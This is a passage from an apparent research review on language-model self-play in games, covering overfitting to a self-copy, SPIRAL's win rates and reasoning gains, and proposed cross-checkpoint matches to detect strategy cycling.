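The cause was that the model had learned to submit the other player's share of the items instead of its own. Suppose the players agree that the first gets two books and a ball and the second gets one book and two hats. If both submit the other's share, the lists still add up and the deal goes through. If only the first player does, both list one book and two hats, and the deal fails.

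This is overfitting to a copy of the model, which can happen without cycling. The games against GPT-4 exposed it because GPT-4 hadn't learned the same habit. Those games can't show whether the round 8 model would lose to the round 3 model, and 100 games are too few to detect a small improvement.

In another experiment from the same study, a decline was also hard to see from self-play scores. The researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played, then ran three rounds of self-play in the version where each player cared only about its own items. Between rounds 2 and 3, the average score with human partners fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while the self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

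### Moving and fixed opponents

SPIRAL, the system that plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, had better results. Liu and colleagues trained models for 400 steps and measured their win rates against versions of themselves from 16 steps earlier. They also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

| Training step | Self-play model against itself 16 steps earlier | Other model against the fixed Gemini opponent |
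|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

The self-play figures fit either steady progress or a slow cycle, because a gradual update in rock, paper, scissors also beats the previous policy by a small margin. Playing the final model against the starting model could distinguish the two. If skill follows a single ranking and each block of 16 steps adds as much as these three did on average, the gains add up to about 280 Elo points over the run, and the final model should win about 84% of games. In a cycle, the small gains would not add up this way.

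Tests outside self-play show real improvement. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the three games raised its average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, over the three training games and three new ones, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. Much of the gain in win rate may come from following the rules more reliably, since the standard instruction-trained version of the model reached 57.6% without the game training. The model trained against Gemini Flash-Lite kept improving against that opponent, but its reasoning gains were smaller and levelled off. A good test opponent is therefore one the model has never trained against.

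SPIRAL also shows that an unstable algorithm can cause a collapse unrelated to cycling. Liu and colleagues modified the standard method by subtracting a running average for each game and side from the results, to correct for advantages such as moving first. Without this step, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* proves that normalising both sides' results together can entirely cancel the strategic part of the learning signal. A model trained that way could fail to improve even in a game where strategies can be perfectly ranked.

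### Matches between checkpoints

No study published between mid-2026 and early December appears to play successive checkpoints of one language model's self-play run against one another. The closest is *GameSmith* (October 2026), which compares a model trained by self-play on automatically generated games with one trained on SPIRAL's three games. The model trained on generated games won 62.7% of series against the model trained on SPIRAL's games. Against a third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it won 42.5% of series, while the model trained on SPIRAL's games won 33.5%.

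These three results fit a single ranking well. If every series that a model didn't win counts as a loss, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the last two figures that the first model will win 59.5% of series against the second. But the models come from two separate training runs, and they already ranked in the same order before self-play began. The SPIRAL-style model also lost a quarter of its games on grids by choosing an occupied square or exceeding its budget, so part of the difference is in how well the models follow rules. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), which trains models on a word-guessing game, leaves out games in which a player breaks the rules, and choices like this can change which model appears to beat which.

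*Digital Red Queen* still provides the clearest count of cycles. Kumar and colleagues found three-way loops among programs written by a language model, but the model itself never changed. Studies that train the model usually have short runs. *S-SPPO* and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both use preference models that can represent loops, but each trains for only three rounds, compared with 3,000 updates in the simulations by Chen and colleagues.

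The matches would take little compute. The four checkpoints of a three-round run form six pairs, and comparing them on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in both orders takes 9,660 verdicts. That is less than a tenth of the calls to GPT-4o that Tsai and colleagues made in a single training run. Longer runs such as SPIRAL's would be better for detecting cycling. Ten checkpoints spread over its 400 steps form 45 pairs. Playing 400 games per pair, or 18,000 in all, would be enough to tell a 55% win rate from an even match.
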